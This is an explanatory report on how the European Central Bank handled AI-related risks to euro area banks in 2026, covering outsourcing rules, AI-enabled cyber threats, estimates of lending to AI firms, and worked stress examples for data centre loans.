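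Machado also said that ambition was "not a red flag", but an unclear strategy or a poor cost-benefit analysis was. For the contract tool, the analysis should include the cost of checking summaries and of keeping enough lawyers to cope with a failure. If the bank needs 400 hours of lawyers' time a week to be safe, the tool saves 400 hours, not 600.

### Depending on an outside provider

The EU's main law on these dependencies is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology in general, so its requirements apply to generative AI even though generative AI is new. A bank's board must approve the bank's framework for managing technology risk (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, 2026).

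Before the bank in the example signs a contract for its review tool, DORA requires it to analyse the risks, including how easily it could replace the provider. The contract must include certain terms, as Linklaters also notes. These cover, among other things, service quality, where the provider keeps the data, help after an incident and the bank's right to end the agreement. The bank must also keep a register of its technology contracts.

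Stricter rules apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The contract must then let the bank inspect and audit the provider, and the bank needs a plan for leaving the provider without disrupting its work. A tool that summarises old contracts for reference might not qualify, but it probably would if the bank later used it to decide whether to release money to borrowers. The bank therefore has to reconsider the classification when employees find new uses for a tool, which happens easily with a general-purpose model.

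The company that sells the tool may rent its model from a developer, which rents computers from a cloud company. Machado said that banks must keep a clear overall view of the risks from such subcontracting when it supports critical or important functions. Without that view, a bank might choose a second supplier as a backup and discover during a failure that both suppliers used the same cloud.

In July 2025 the ECB published a guide to how it expects banks to apply DORA to cloud services. Machado highlighted its advice to rely less on a cloud provider's proprietary technology and to test alternatives for important services. For 2026-28 the ECB also planned a campaign of on-site inspections at more vulnerable banks to examine how they manage outside providers. Supervisors would separately examine whether selected banks were ready for a disruption at a major cloud provider.

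DORA cannot remove banks' dependence on outside technology providers. The ECB wrote in its 2026-28 priorities that banks relied heavily on a handful of them, many based outside the EU. A right to audit a provider does not make a large model easy to understand, and an exit plan is of little use if the alternative providers have the same weakness. The EU has therefore added direct oversight of the technology providers most important to the financial sector. The ECB supported this oversight, which it expected to start in January 2026, but said it did not replace a bank's own checks.

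### The AI Act and credit scoring

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people. It classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. This category covers only assessments of people, so it excludes models that rate business borrowers. It would not normally include a tool that summarises contracts either, unless the bank used it to judge whether a person could repay.

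The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A bank that builds its own credit scoring model has these duties.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules would apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

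National market surveillance authorities, not the ECB, enforce the Act, so the ECB's work does not depend on which date applies. Machado gave biased data as an example of a problem that concerns both kinds of authority, because it can lead a bank to treat applicants unfairly and to misprice risk.

### From workshops to a deadline

The ECB made firmer demands about a different risk, that attackers would use AI against banks. A bank faces this risk even if it uses no AI itself. In spring 2026, new models such as Anthropic's Mythos proved particularly good at finding weaknesses in software.

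Supervisors began by meeting the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, on 12 May and holding an industry event on 26 May. That day, AFME sent the ECB a list of requests, *Frontier AI* (2026). It asked supervisors to delay on-site inspections and security tests and to cancel that year's questionnaire on IT risk, because these took up the time of the specialists who had to fix the banks' systems. It also asked for more tolerance of service interruptions during urgent repairs, and for pressure on critical technology providers to improve their own security.

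The argument about specialists' time is reasonable, but banks also have an interest in fewer inspections. An inspection can reveal a weakness that the bank has missed, as the ECB's inspections of property lending often did, and postponing the inspection leaves that weakness in place for longer.

On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of all the banks it supervises directly. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), told them to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October. Each plan had to set out specific measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and a timetable. In the short term, banks were to repair software weaknesses faster, improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Longer-term work included replacing outdated systems and rehearsing how to recover from a serious failure.

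Buch wrote that AI increased the speed and scale of the risks, which made it more urgent for banks to fix problems that supervisors had already found. She also reminded banks that they remained fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology. A bank could ask a supplier to act faster, but it was still responsible for its own checks.

The ECB granted part of what the industry wanted. It moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider changes to inspections case by case, but it did not grant a general delay. Buch also asked banks to make urgent repairs possible while keeping their operations stable, which is stricter than the lobby group's request that interruptions be tolerated.

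The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) issued its own warning on the same day. It had raised its assessment of system-wide cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (Katanich, 2026). The warning (ESRB, 2026) cites the ECB's request for action plans as an example of what authorities were doing, but provides no separate evidence that the plans would work.

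The law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of supervisors' expectations and thought national authorities would make similar demands of smaller banks. Law firms earn fees from advising on such demands, but the description fits the change in method. The letter went to every significant bank and set a deadline, whereas the workshops involved selected banks and were meant to inform supervisors. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) also mentions a reassuring report by the EU's financial supervisory agencies, which found relatively few cybersecurity cases among major technology incidents. Those incidents mostly predate the newest models, so they are limited evidence about the threat that worried the ECB.

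The letter also encouraged banks to consider using AI tools to defend themselves, after a thorough assessment and with human oversight. These tools could help banks find and fix weaknesses faster, but they could also make banks more dependent on the small group of AI suppliers that Machado had warned about in February.

By 9 November, supervisors were assessing the banks' plans, which set out what each bank intended to do and spend. The ECB intended to discuss each plan with the bank concerned, compare the plans to find common weaknesses, and share good practices with the industry.

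Many banks were starting from a weak position. The ECB's latest yearly review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders (Walker, 20 November 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). That figure does not distinguish minor problems from serious ones, but nearly three-quarters of lenders also received poor supervisory scores. Operational and technology risk had already received the worst average scores in the 2025 review, before the models that prompted the July letter appeared.

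## October and November 2026: how much euro area banks lend to AI firms

On 9 November 2026, Claudia Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, met the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area. In its written overview for the meeting, the ECB estimated AI-related lending at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of euro area banks' total committed corporate exposures. The ECB gave this figure in a footnote to its statement that significant banks play a "relatively minor role" in funding the AI supply chain directly.

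The figure is almost the same as the €62.5 billion that 12 banks had lent to private credit funds in 2024, but this is a coincidence. The borrowers are different, and the private credit figure includes only money the funds had already drawn.

### How the ECB produced the estimate

The estimate comes from AnaCredit, the euro area's loan-by-loan register of bank credit to companies. The register classifies each borrower by industry using NACE, the EU's standard classification of businesses. NACE has no code for AI, so the ECB chose several industries that it associates with AI development and added up the lending to companies in them.

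| ECB's group | Industries and codes | Example of a company with little connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Data processing and hosting (J63.11) | A host of small businesses' websites |
| Semiconductors | Electronic components (C26.1), computers (C26.2), computer wholesale (G46.51) | A distributor of office printers |
| Software developers | Software other than games (J58.29), programming (J62.01), IT consultancy (J62.02) | A maker of payroll software |

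The ECB's list of software codes also includes J65.03, which does not exist in NACE. The ECB probably meant J62.03, which covers companies that run other firms' computer systems.

A code describes a company's main business, not the purpose of a loan. The developer in the first example had drawn €60 million of a €100 million loan. The estimate counts committed exposure, so it includes the full €100 million if the developer's code is J63.11. It includes none of the loan if the code is for real estate, even though the building and the risk are the same.

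The two published numbers also give a rough total for all corporate lending:

€62 billion ÷ 1.2% = about €5.2 trillion

Because the ECB rounded the percentage, the true total could be between about €5.0 trillion and €5.4 trillion. The ECB did not say how much of the €62 billion went to each of the three groups, so the share that went to data centres is unknown.

### Loans the estimate leaves out

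The ECB pointed out two gaps in the estimate. It excludes companies with the code L68.20, for renting out or operating property, which some data centres may have. It also excludes indirect lending, such as loans through special purpose vehicles.

Developers often borrow through such vehicles, so the second gap could be large. In the earlier example, a bank had six links to one data centre, worth €420 million in total. The estimate would probably include the €150 million credit line to the cloud company and the €40 million loan to the chip supplier. It would leave out the €100 million loan to the vehicle that owns the site, which is the only one of the six links that most people would call a data centre loan. It would also leave out the links to the builder, the electricity supplier and the private credit fund.

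The Oracle-linked campuses in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Texas together raised more than $56 billion of construction debt from dozens of banks in 2025, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report in Chinese. That is roughly €51 billion, or more than four-fifths of the ECB's €62 billion estimate. Euro area banks provided only part of the debt and have since sold some of their share. If they still held a fifth of it, and the ECB's estimate left that fifth out, including it would raise the estimate by about €10 billion.

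The estimate can also miss large technology companies whose main business has a different code. If the register lists Amazon as a retailer, for instance, a bank's credit line to Amazon would not count, even if Amazon used the money to build data centres.

### Loans that may not belong in it

The software codes could make the estimate too high. They cover most companies that write programs or advise on computer systems, including many that were in business long before generative AI. A firm that maintains a hospital's booking system would count in full. Some of these companies would suffer if AI succeeded, because customers could use it to write their own software.

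The two kinds of error can offset each other, so a total that is roughly right can still mislead supervisors about the kind of risk banks have taken. Suppose that half of the €62 billion went to companies with little connection to AI, and that banks had lent €40 billion to data centres that the codes missed. The corrected total would be €71 billion, only about 15% higher than the published figure. But the money at risk from a fall in demand for AI computing would be quite different, because €40 billion of it would depend on a small number of large projects and their tenants.

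The codes are more useful for following changes over time. If the ECB repeats the calculation with the same codes every quarter, a sharp rise would suggest that banks are lending more to these industries, even if the level is wrong. But the calculation would miss a shift towards special purpose vehicles, through which much of the largest construction lending takes place.

### What Société Générale and ING have lent and sold

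Figures from individual banks cover a little of what the estimate omits. The French bank Société Générale provided €7.2 billion of data centre financing in 2026 and sold more than half of it to investors, according to The News International's *SocGen announces AI slowdown* (2026), which cites Reuters. The bank therefore kept less than €3.6 billion of that financing, though its total exposure could be higher because it also has loans from earlier years.

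In November it was trying to sell about $300 million of its older loans, for the Wisconsin and Texas campuses, as 星島日報 reported. The Dutch bank ING was selling about $500 million of data centre loans. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, describes an auction of 12 loans, with bids of at least $10 million due by 19 November. The loans included a $25 million share of the New Mexico debt and loans to the data centre operators Vantage and CyrusOne. Banks often sell loans, but a large portfolio of only data centre loans was unusual.

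Both accounts of the ING sale are based on unnamed sources, and neither gives the bank's total lending to data centres. One bank's figure is a year's new financing and the other's is the size of an auction, so the two cannot be added together.

#### What the prices suggest

Offers for the Wisconsin and Texas loans were above 90 cents for each dollar owed, while the New Mexico loan was likely to sell for about 85 cents. The New Mexico project faced delays because it was still waiting for power permits. At these prices, Société Générale would lose less than $30 million on its $300 million, and ING would lose about $3.75 million on its share of the New Mexico debt.

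A price of 85 cents can reflect both expected losses and buyers' desire for a higher return than the loan pays. If buyers were content with the interest and thought a default would cost 40% of the loan, the price would imply a 37.5% chance of default (15 ÷ 40). But if a loan had four years left, a buyer who wanted about 3 percentage points more interest a year would pay only around 90 cents, even if certain of being repaid. The prices for Wisconsin and Texas could therefore reflect higher interest rates and cautious investors more than any trouble at the sites. The gap between those prices and the New Mexico price is better evidence of a problem with one project.

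Dozens of other banks lent to the same three projects. A bank that intends to keep a loan generally values it by the repayments it expects, not by the price another bank got for its share. One bank can therefore record a loss on a sale while another still reports its share of the same loan at close to full value. Supervisors can compare the sale prices with banks' internal estimates.

#### Caution or worry?

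The people who described the sales said they were mainly portfolio management, not an attempt to get rid of bad loans. The sales had been going on for months, but banks sped them up after the Democrats' success in the US midterm elections made stricter rules for data centres seem more likely, as they wanted to tidy their balance sheets before the end of the year.

Anne-Christine Champion, co-head of Société Générale's Global Banking and Investor Solutions division, gave a similar explanation. She expected demand for new data centre financing to slow, but said "we don't see it yet fully". The bank was changing its loan terms, turning down some deals and, like other banks, selling some exposure at a discount, according to 东方财富网's *法兴银行预计数据中心建设热潮将降温 拟收紧贷款标准* (2026), a report in Chinese. Champion called this good risk management and denied that it reflected wider concern about the quality of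 the loans.

A bank looking for buyers for its loans has a strong incentive to describe them as sound. But a bank can also sensibly sell good loans if too many of them depend on one industry and could fail together. Société Générale's stricter lending standards and refused deals are harder to explain by a wish to spread its lending alone, and suggest that it also thinks new projects have become riskier.

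#### Where the risk goes

If a bank sells a loan to another euro area bank, the risk stays among the banks the ECB supervises. If the buyer is a fund that has borrowed from a bank, some of the risk may return to banks in a form that AnaCredit's industry codes do not link to AI. European banks, including British ones, disclosed €120 billion of exposure to private credit in the first quarter of 2026 (Walker, 2026, *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure*), but gaps in their reports made the banks hard to compare.

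AnaCredit would still show the full loan after a significant risk transfer, even though investors had agreed to cover part of any loss. The estimate would then overstate the bank's risk, as long as the investors could pay. The ECB's November Financial Stability Review included a box on banks' reliance on providers of this protection.

### How large the losses could be

A simple calculation puts the €62 billion in proportion. Suppose that 10% of it defaults and that banks lose 40% of the amount in default. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts:

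€62 billion × 10% × 40% = about €2.5 billion

The ECB's May study of private credit implies that euro area banks have about €2.5 trillion of equity. The loss would therefore be about 0.1% of equity.

The estimate is doubled here to allow for what it leaves out. The table also shows a much harsher case, which uses the default and loss rates that the May study assumed for software companies.

| Lending | 10% defaults, banks lose 40% of it | 30% defaults, banks lose 80% of it |
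|---|---|---|
| €62 billion | €2.5 billion (0.1% of equity) | €15 billion (0.6%) |
| €124 billion | €5 billion (0.2%) | €30 billion (1.2%) |

The ECB's figures don't show that doubling is the right correction. But even a much larger correction would not change the answer for the banking system as a whole. Banks' AI lending would have to be about €1 trillion, nearly 17 times the estimate, for them to lose 10% of their equity in the harsher case.

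The euro area average does not show how much losses could differ between banks. If ten banks with €600 billion of equity between them had made all €124 billion of the loans, the harsher case would cost them 5% of their equity. They would still have most of their capital, but they might lend less to other customers. A smaller bank that had put a large part of its equity into a few projects could be in danger.

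The calculation also covers only loans to the companies that build and supply AI. It leaves out a fall in share and bond prices, which caused most of the losses in the May study, and the effect of a slump on borrowers outside the industry.

### The November Review on AI debt

The ECB published its *Financial Stability Review* on 18 November, nine days after the Eurogroup meeting. A year earlier, it had emphasised that hyperscalers had high profits and little debt. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026, in Swedish) reports that by November 2026 most of them were spending more on AI infrastructure than their operations brought in, and that they had issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market that year. They now rivalled financial companies as the largest issuers.

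The ECB also counted off-balance-sheet commitments, which do not yet appear as debt. At Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic, these totalled more than $4 trillion in the second quarter, well above the companies' recorded liabilities (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, Fortune). A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had published its own count of more than $3 trillion at seven large technology companies. The Fed's count included leases that had not started, guarantees of a site's future value, and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the service.

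Both totals are far above the $662 billion that Moody's estimated early in the year for five companies' future leases. Part of the difference is because the figures count different things, so it does not measure growth.

#### From a tenant's promise to a bank's loan

Under American accounting rules, a company does not record a lease as a liability until it starts using the asset. If a cloud company signs a 15-year lease on a site that will open in 2028, the lease may not appear on its 2026 balance sheet. Yet the site's owner can already use the signed lease to borrow from banks, bond investors or private credit funds. Adding the $4 trillion to banks' lending would therefore count the same projects twice. The figure matters to a bank because its borrower's tenant has made many similar commitments to others and must pay for all of them from the same income.

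The $4 trillion can also include several promises that depend on one customer. Suppose an AI developer agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from a cloud company, which agrees to pay $8 billion to rent the data centres it needs. The commitments total $18 billion, but the cloud company is relying on the developer's $10 billion to cover its rent. If the developer cannot pay, the cloud company still owes the $8 billion.

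Chipmakers make demand harder to judge when they finance their own customers' purchases. If a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a cloud company and the cloud company spends it on that chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales that depended on its own cash. The ECB warned that such arrangements inflate expected revenues. A bank assessing a borrower's order book would need to know who paid for the orders.

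If AI earnings disappointed, the ECB expected the hidden debt to move onto balance sheets gradually, making companies look more indebted and weakening their credit ratings. Investors already wanted more interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same ratings, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB thought this could mean investors considered the ratings too generous. The large volume of new bonds could also explain the higher rates.

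The ECB drew parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles because of the fast move into debt, although it did not call AI a bubble. One parallel is that the debts last longer than much of what they paid for, particularly advanced chips. But the companies were also raising a lot of money from shareholders. Colliander reported that ECB staff expected American stock market listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from around $44 billion in 2025. Not all of this went to AI companies, but where it did, it gave lenders a larger cushion against losses, at the risk of passing losses to less informed investors.

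#### Why the ECB worried less about banks

The estimate of €62 billion supports the ECB's view that banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, and the loss calculations suggest that this view would hold even if the estimate had fairly large errors. Both are much less informative about problems that could reach banks through non-banks, because the estimate excludes indirect lending.

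Colliander reports that bad loans made up a record low 2.2% of banks' lending in September. This is a good sign for banks' general health but weak evidence about their data centre loans, because a developer often pays interest out of the loan itself during construction. A project can therefore be in trouble for some time before it misses a payment.

Euro area non-banks were more exposed than banks, with American technology and AI companies making up 16% to 26% of the shares they held. The ECB warned of an "abrupt market repricing" if opinion about AI changed, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). In July, the American hedge fund Situational Awareness had nearly collapsed after its bets on AI with borrowed money went wrong, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion.

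### How banks rate companies that AI affects

The estimate covers 1.2% of banks' corporate lending. Most of the other borrowers do not build AI, but it may change their costs, products and competitors. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that the ECB published in October, found that banks came to regard companies in industries highly exposed to AI as about 5% safer.

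The paper uses "exposed" differently, to mean that AI could do or assist with much of an industry's work. An accounting firm that has never bought a chip or rented data centre space could be highly exposed in this sense. The paper's results are therefore no evidence that loans to data centres are safe.

#### The data and the comparison

Buchetti and colleagues also used AnaCredit, which records lending of more than €25,000 to companies. They studied unlisted non-financial companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 through 2024. This gave them about 6.8 million observations, each for one company, one bank and one quarter.

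Each bank reports its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default. The paper compares these estimates before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It measures public attention to AI in each country with Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages about AI, and ranks industries by several existing indices of exposure to AI.

When attention rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, banks' estimates of the probability of default fell by about 5% for the most exposed quarter of industries, relative to other borrowers. A 5% fall would take a 2% probability to 1.9%. The result was similar with five different measures of exposure. It also held for companies that stayed with the same bank, so moves to more lenient banks do not explain it.

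The fall was about 7% for companies that relied less on labour and about 3% for those that relied on it more. A factory that uses AI to prepare its invoices saves money, while a firm that sells its employees' time may find that customers need less of it.

Banks' estimates also depended on how much they had lent to an industry before. When two banks lent to the same company in the same quarter, the one with at least 10% of its earlier corporate lending in that company's industry cut its estimate by about 11% to 16% more. A long relationship with the company made no difference. The specialist banks may have understood AI better, or been too hopeful about an industry they already depended on. The data up to 2024 do not show which banks were right.

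#### A smaller advantage for market leaders

In highly exposed industries, banks became less favourable to the largest companies relative to the smallest. The market leader's estimated default risk rose by about 8% relative to its smallest competitor's for each one-standard-deviation rise in attention.

The leader could still look safer than before. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability of default and its smallest competitor with 3%. If the competitor's probability falls to 2.7%, an 8% rise in the leader's probability relative to the competitor's would put the leader at about 0.97%. Both probabilities have fallen, but the competitor is now about 2.8 times as likely to default as the leader, down from three times.

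Lending changed in the same direction. Compared with the smallest competitor, a leader had 3.8% less drawn credit and 2.4% less committed credit. It was also more likely to lose an existing lender and less likely to gain a new one. Leaders may have wanted to borrow less, so the banks' opinions need not have caused the change. But leaders' advantage in avoiding late payments also shrank in these industries, by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that the banks' opinions had some basis. The banks may have foreseen this decline or reacted to early signs of it.

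#### What a mistake would cost

The study measures exposure by industry, not whether a particular company used AI, so the 5% fall does not prove that AI made these companies safer. Energy prices and interest rates also changed greatly after 2022 and may have affected exposed industries differently from others.

If banks are too optimistic, their provisions will be too low, and so will their capital where they use their own models to calculate it. Suppose a quarter of the €5.2 trillion in corporate lending goes to highly exposed industries, with a 1% annual probability of default and a 40% loss after default. The expected loss is €5.2 billion a year, and cutting the default estimates by 5% reduces it by only €260 million. If AI instead increased defaults in these industries by half, banks would lose an extra €2.6 billion a year. That is about as much as they would lose if 10% of the €62 billion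 in loans to AI firms defaulted, with the same 40% loss.

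## November 2026: the ECB considers a review of data centre loans

On 6 November 2026, three days before the ECB gave finance ministers its estimate of AI lending, news outlets reported that it might examine banks' data centre loans in much greater detail. Senior ECB officials had raised the idea internally and with banks. They wanted to assess the risk from sharp swings in investors' mood and in the value of AI companies, according to unnamed people cited by 东方财富网, a Chinese financial website.

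The review might include on-site inspections of how banks forecast a project's cash flow, value its collateral and set aside provisions for defaults. In February, supervisors had asked a few banks for details of their lending. Inspectors would also test whether the banks' calculations made sense. EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026) reported that inspections were only one option and that the ECB had not decided the review's scope. One of the unnamed sources expected any review to be narrower than the ECB's earlier review of leveraged finance, or loans to heavily indebted companies.

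The two accounts are so similar that they probably repeat one original report, in which case they don't confirm each other. The ECB could also drop the idea after officials have mentioned it to banks. In her letter to members of the European Parliament, published the same day, Lagarde wrote that the ECB was closely watching how companies financed AI construction. She did not mention a review, but she would have had little reason to announce one before the ECB had decided on it.

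The news came at the end of a bad week for technology shares. The Democrats had won both houses of the US Congress, and investors feared tighter limits on building data centres. On 5 November alone, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost $2.3 trillion in value. Local voters also backed tighter limits in at least 46 of roughly 50 data centre votes in 2026, according to Ballotpedia, a website that tracks US elections, as reported by EconoTimes. ECB officials had probably begun discussing a review before the election, since by that Friday they had already raised it internally and with banks.

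### What inspectors would test

Suppose a bank lends €700 million at 6% interest, to be repaid over 20 years, on a data centre worth €1 billion. The site earns €80 million a year after running costs. The owner makes the same payment every year:

€700 million × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻²⁰) = about €61 million

Income covers the payment 1.31 times. The main lease ends after five years, and the owner can find a new tenant only at a lower rent, so income falls by 30%. Buyers of data centres have also become more cautious and now want a yearly return, or yield, of 9% on the purchase price instead of 8%.

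| | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after costs | €80 million | €56 million |
| Yearly loan payment | €61 million | €61 million |
| Income divided by payment | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Remaining debt | €700 million | €593 million |
| Value of the site (income ÷ yield) | €1 billion | €622 million |
| Debt as a share of value | 70% | 95% |

The site's estimated value is still higher than the debt. But a bank that has to sell quickly might accept 20% less than that estimate, or about €498 million. That would leave €95 million, or 16% of the debt, unpaid.

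#### The cash flow forecast

Income can fall by about 24% and still cover the payment, so a bank that tested the loan against a 20% fall would have called it safe. Inspectors would ask how the bank chose the 20% figure, and whether the forecast assumed that the tenant would renew at the old rent.

They would also check what happens if interest rates change. Many loans must be refinanced long before 20 years are up. If the owner had to replace the €593 million with a new 15-year loan at 8%, the payment would rise to €69 million. Even the original income of €80 million would cover that payment only 1.16 times.

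#### The value of the collateral

The site's income fell by 30%, but its value fell by 38% because buyers also wanted a higher yield. A forced sale would leave about €33 million unpaid at a yield of 8%, and about €145 million at 10%. Few large AI data centres have been sold in a slump, so a valuer has little evidence for choosing one yield over another. ECB inspectors often found collateral values out of line with the market in their earlier campaign on commercial property, even though valuers there had far more sales to go by.

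A bank also has to know whether anyone else has a claim on the site. The BIS recently warned that poor disclosure of the terms of data centre deals could allow borrowers to pledge the same asset more than once, 东方财富网 reported. If another lender had a claim of equal rank for €100 million, the two would share the €498 million from the sale, and the bank's loss would rise from €95 million to about €167 million.

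#### The provision

The provision starts small because it covers only defaults in the next twelve months. If the bank estimates a 1% chance of default in that period and a €95 million loss if it happens, it sets aside €0.95 million. Once the risk has increased significantly, the provision must cover defaults over the loan's remaining life. A 40% chance of default would then raise it to €38 million, ignoring interest and later repayments. After a default, it would be close to the full €95 million.

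For the first of these calculations, the bank needs to estimate the site's value in the conditions that would cause a default. The owner will probably default only after income has fallen, and by then the site will be worth far less than €1 billion. Using the current value of €1 billion would be a serious mistake. At that value, a forced sale would bring in €800 million, more than the debt, so the bank might conclude that it could not lose anything and set aside nothing.

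Another difficulty is that a borrower can keep paying on time long after the risk of the loan has risen. The rules presume that risk has increased significantly when a payment is more than 30 days late, and that a borrower has defaulted when one is 90 days late, although a bank can argue otherwise. In the example, the owner is short by only €5 million a year, so a reserve equal to six months' payments, about €30 million, would let it pay on time for six years. The bank should still raise its provision much earlier, because the rules also require it to use information about the future, such as a lost tenant or a lower rent. Inspectors would therefore check whether the bank had written warning signs into its procedures before any payment was late.

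The bank could also hide the problem by giving the owner more time. If it spread the €593 million over 20 more years instead of 15, the payment would fall to about €52 million, and the lower income would cover it again. This may be a sensible way to avoid a forced sale, but under accounting rules, granting better terms only because the borrower is in trouble is possible evidence of a default.

Waiting works if income stays at €56 million and the owner uses its reserve to keep paying, because after four years the owner will owe €481 million, less than the forced sale would raise. If income keeps falling, the bank will have lost four years in which it could have sold the site for more. A bank has good reason to assume that income will hold steady, because that allows a smaller provision. Inspectors can check this assumption against recent leases at similar sites.

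### How the lease, the tenant, the equipment and the power supply change the loss

#### Lease length

The loss in the example is large partly because the lease ends so early. The table shows what would happen if the rent and the site's value fell by the same amounts later.

| Lease ends after | Remaining debt | Left unpaid after a forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | €593 million | €95 million |
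| 7 years | €540 million | €42 million |
| 10 years | €449 million | Nothing |
| 15 years | €257 million | Nothing |

The banks in Asia and the Pacific that typically want contracts of at least seven to ten years would therefore avoid most or all of the loss. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of long leases, because a ten-year-old site would probably sell for less than a five-year-old one. A further 10% off the price would eliminate the margin in the ten-year case.

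Some data centre projects receive loans before signing a tenant, which the property industry calls speculative financing. On 5 November, news outlets reported that the Bank of England was asking market participants about these loans. For such a project, the €80 million of income is only a forecast. If the owner had let half the space by the first year and earned €40 million, it would be €21 million short.

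#### The tenant

A long lease protects the bank only while the tenant can pay the rent. If the tenant goes bankrupt after five years and the site stands empty for a year before the bank sells it, unpaid interest brings the debt to €628 million. The bank's loss then rises to about €130 million, not counting the cost of looking after the empty building.

Bond prices give inspectors one way to check a bank's estimate of a tenant's default risk. On 2 November, Alphabet issued €6 billion of bonds, and those due in 2045 paid 1.85 percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate, a clearly larger premium than similar bonds had paid in May. Two days later, Meta paid about 1.4 times Alphabet's premium. If a bank had not changed its estimate since May, inspectors could ask why investors disagreed. The bank might reasonably answer that the large supply of new bonds had raised the premiums.

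A tenant that can afford the rent may still be able to get out of the contract. Oracle sent the developer of the New Mexico campus a notice of force majeure, a clause that can excuse a company from its obligations because of events beyond its control. According to 东方财富网, the notice meant Oracle might not carry out the contract as planned. A bank that judged the loan by Oracle's credit rating alone would have missed this risk. Inspectors would need to read the lease to see when the tenant can delay its rent, reduce it or leave.

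Lagarde also wrote in her letter that AI companies' stakes in one another and their promises to one another add to the risks from rising debt. A tenant's credit rating may take these ties into account, but the bank should not assume that it does.

#### Ageing equipment

The €80 million is income after running costs, but a bank's forecast may leave out the cost of replacing cooling and electrical equipment. If the owner has to set aside €10 million a year for this, income covers the payment only 1.15 times at the start. After the 30% fall in income described above, the site would earn €46 million rather than €56 million. The loss in a forced sale would nearly double, to about €184 million, or 31% of the debt.

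The owner would need to save far more if it also owned the computers, which age much faster than the cooling system. In some data centres the tenant owns them, which protects the owner's lender from that cost. But a tenant whose computers have become obsolete may leave when its lease ends rather than buy new ones for the same building.

#### Power

A site without enough electricity cannot earn its full rent. If the grid connection comes a year late and the owner adds the unpaid interest to the loan, the debt grows to €742 million before the site opens. The yearly payment rises to about €65 million, and income covers it 1.24 times instead of 1.31, which the owner can probably manage.

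A permanent shortage is far worse. If the site can get only 70% of its designed power, it might earn €56 million a year from the start. The owner would still owe €700 million, so a forced sale at the same price would leave the bank about €202 million short, or 29% of the loan, even if the site were fully let to an excellent tenant.

Because of these differences, an industry-wide figure for lending is a poor guide to losses. Two banks could each lend €700 million against a €1 billion data centre, and one could lose nothing while the other lost more than €200 million.

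### The earlier review of loans to indebted companies

The ECB has pressed banks about a fast-growing type of lending before. In 2017, it published guidance on leveraged transactions, then spent years pushing banks to follow it. The guidance mainly covered loans to companies whose debt was more than four times their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and loans to companies owned by private equity firms. The ECB told banks that loans taking a company's debt above six times those earnings should be exceptional.

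A similar limit would not work for data centres. The owner in the example owes 8.75 times its yearly income on the day the site opens, even though it can comfortably pay its debts. A project with a long lease can carry more debt than an ordinary company because its income is more predictable, at least while the lease lasts. Supervisors could instead ask banks to require a minimum ratio of income to loan payments, or a lease that runs until the owner has repaid most of the debt.

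The leveraged finance campaign strained relations between supervisors and banks. The reports of November 2026 do not include the banks' objections. One likely source of friction is that banks following such guidance can lose business to lenders not bound by it, such as private credit funds. Those lenders may then make the loans anyway, and supervisors would have less information about them.

After the ECB's 2025 review, six banks still had small capital charges for leveraged finance. The long dispute led to no separate charge for most of the significant banks, but the guidance may also have made banks more careful in ways that a capital charge does not measure.

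This history may be why one of the unnamed people stressed that a data centre review would be narrower. Reviewing a few banks' loan files would be easier to finish than a campaign to make every bank follow a general limit. But it would also affect far fewer loans, since banks outside the review would have little reason to change their methods unless the ECB published its findings.

### Is a review worth it?

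#### The risk to banks

Direct lending is an estimated 1.2% of banks' corporate lending, which looks too small to threaten the banking system. If a single bank with €50 billion of equity held €5 billion of loans like the invented one, and a third of them ended with the same 16% loss, it would lose about €270 million, or roughly 0.5% of its equity.

But those loans would probably not fail independently. In a slump across the AI industry, the same bank could lose 31% on all of them, as in the case with ageing equipment. It would lose about €1.6 billion, or 3% of its equity. The bank would survive, but the loss would be nearly six times as large. A review could show which loss a bank had prepared for.

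Inspectors going through a bank's files would also find the loans to special purpose vehicles that the ECB's estimate leaves out. This is a strong reason for at least a limited review.

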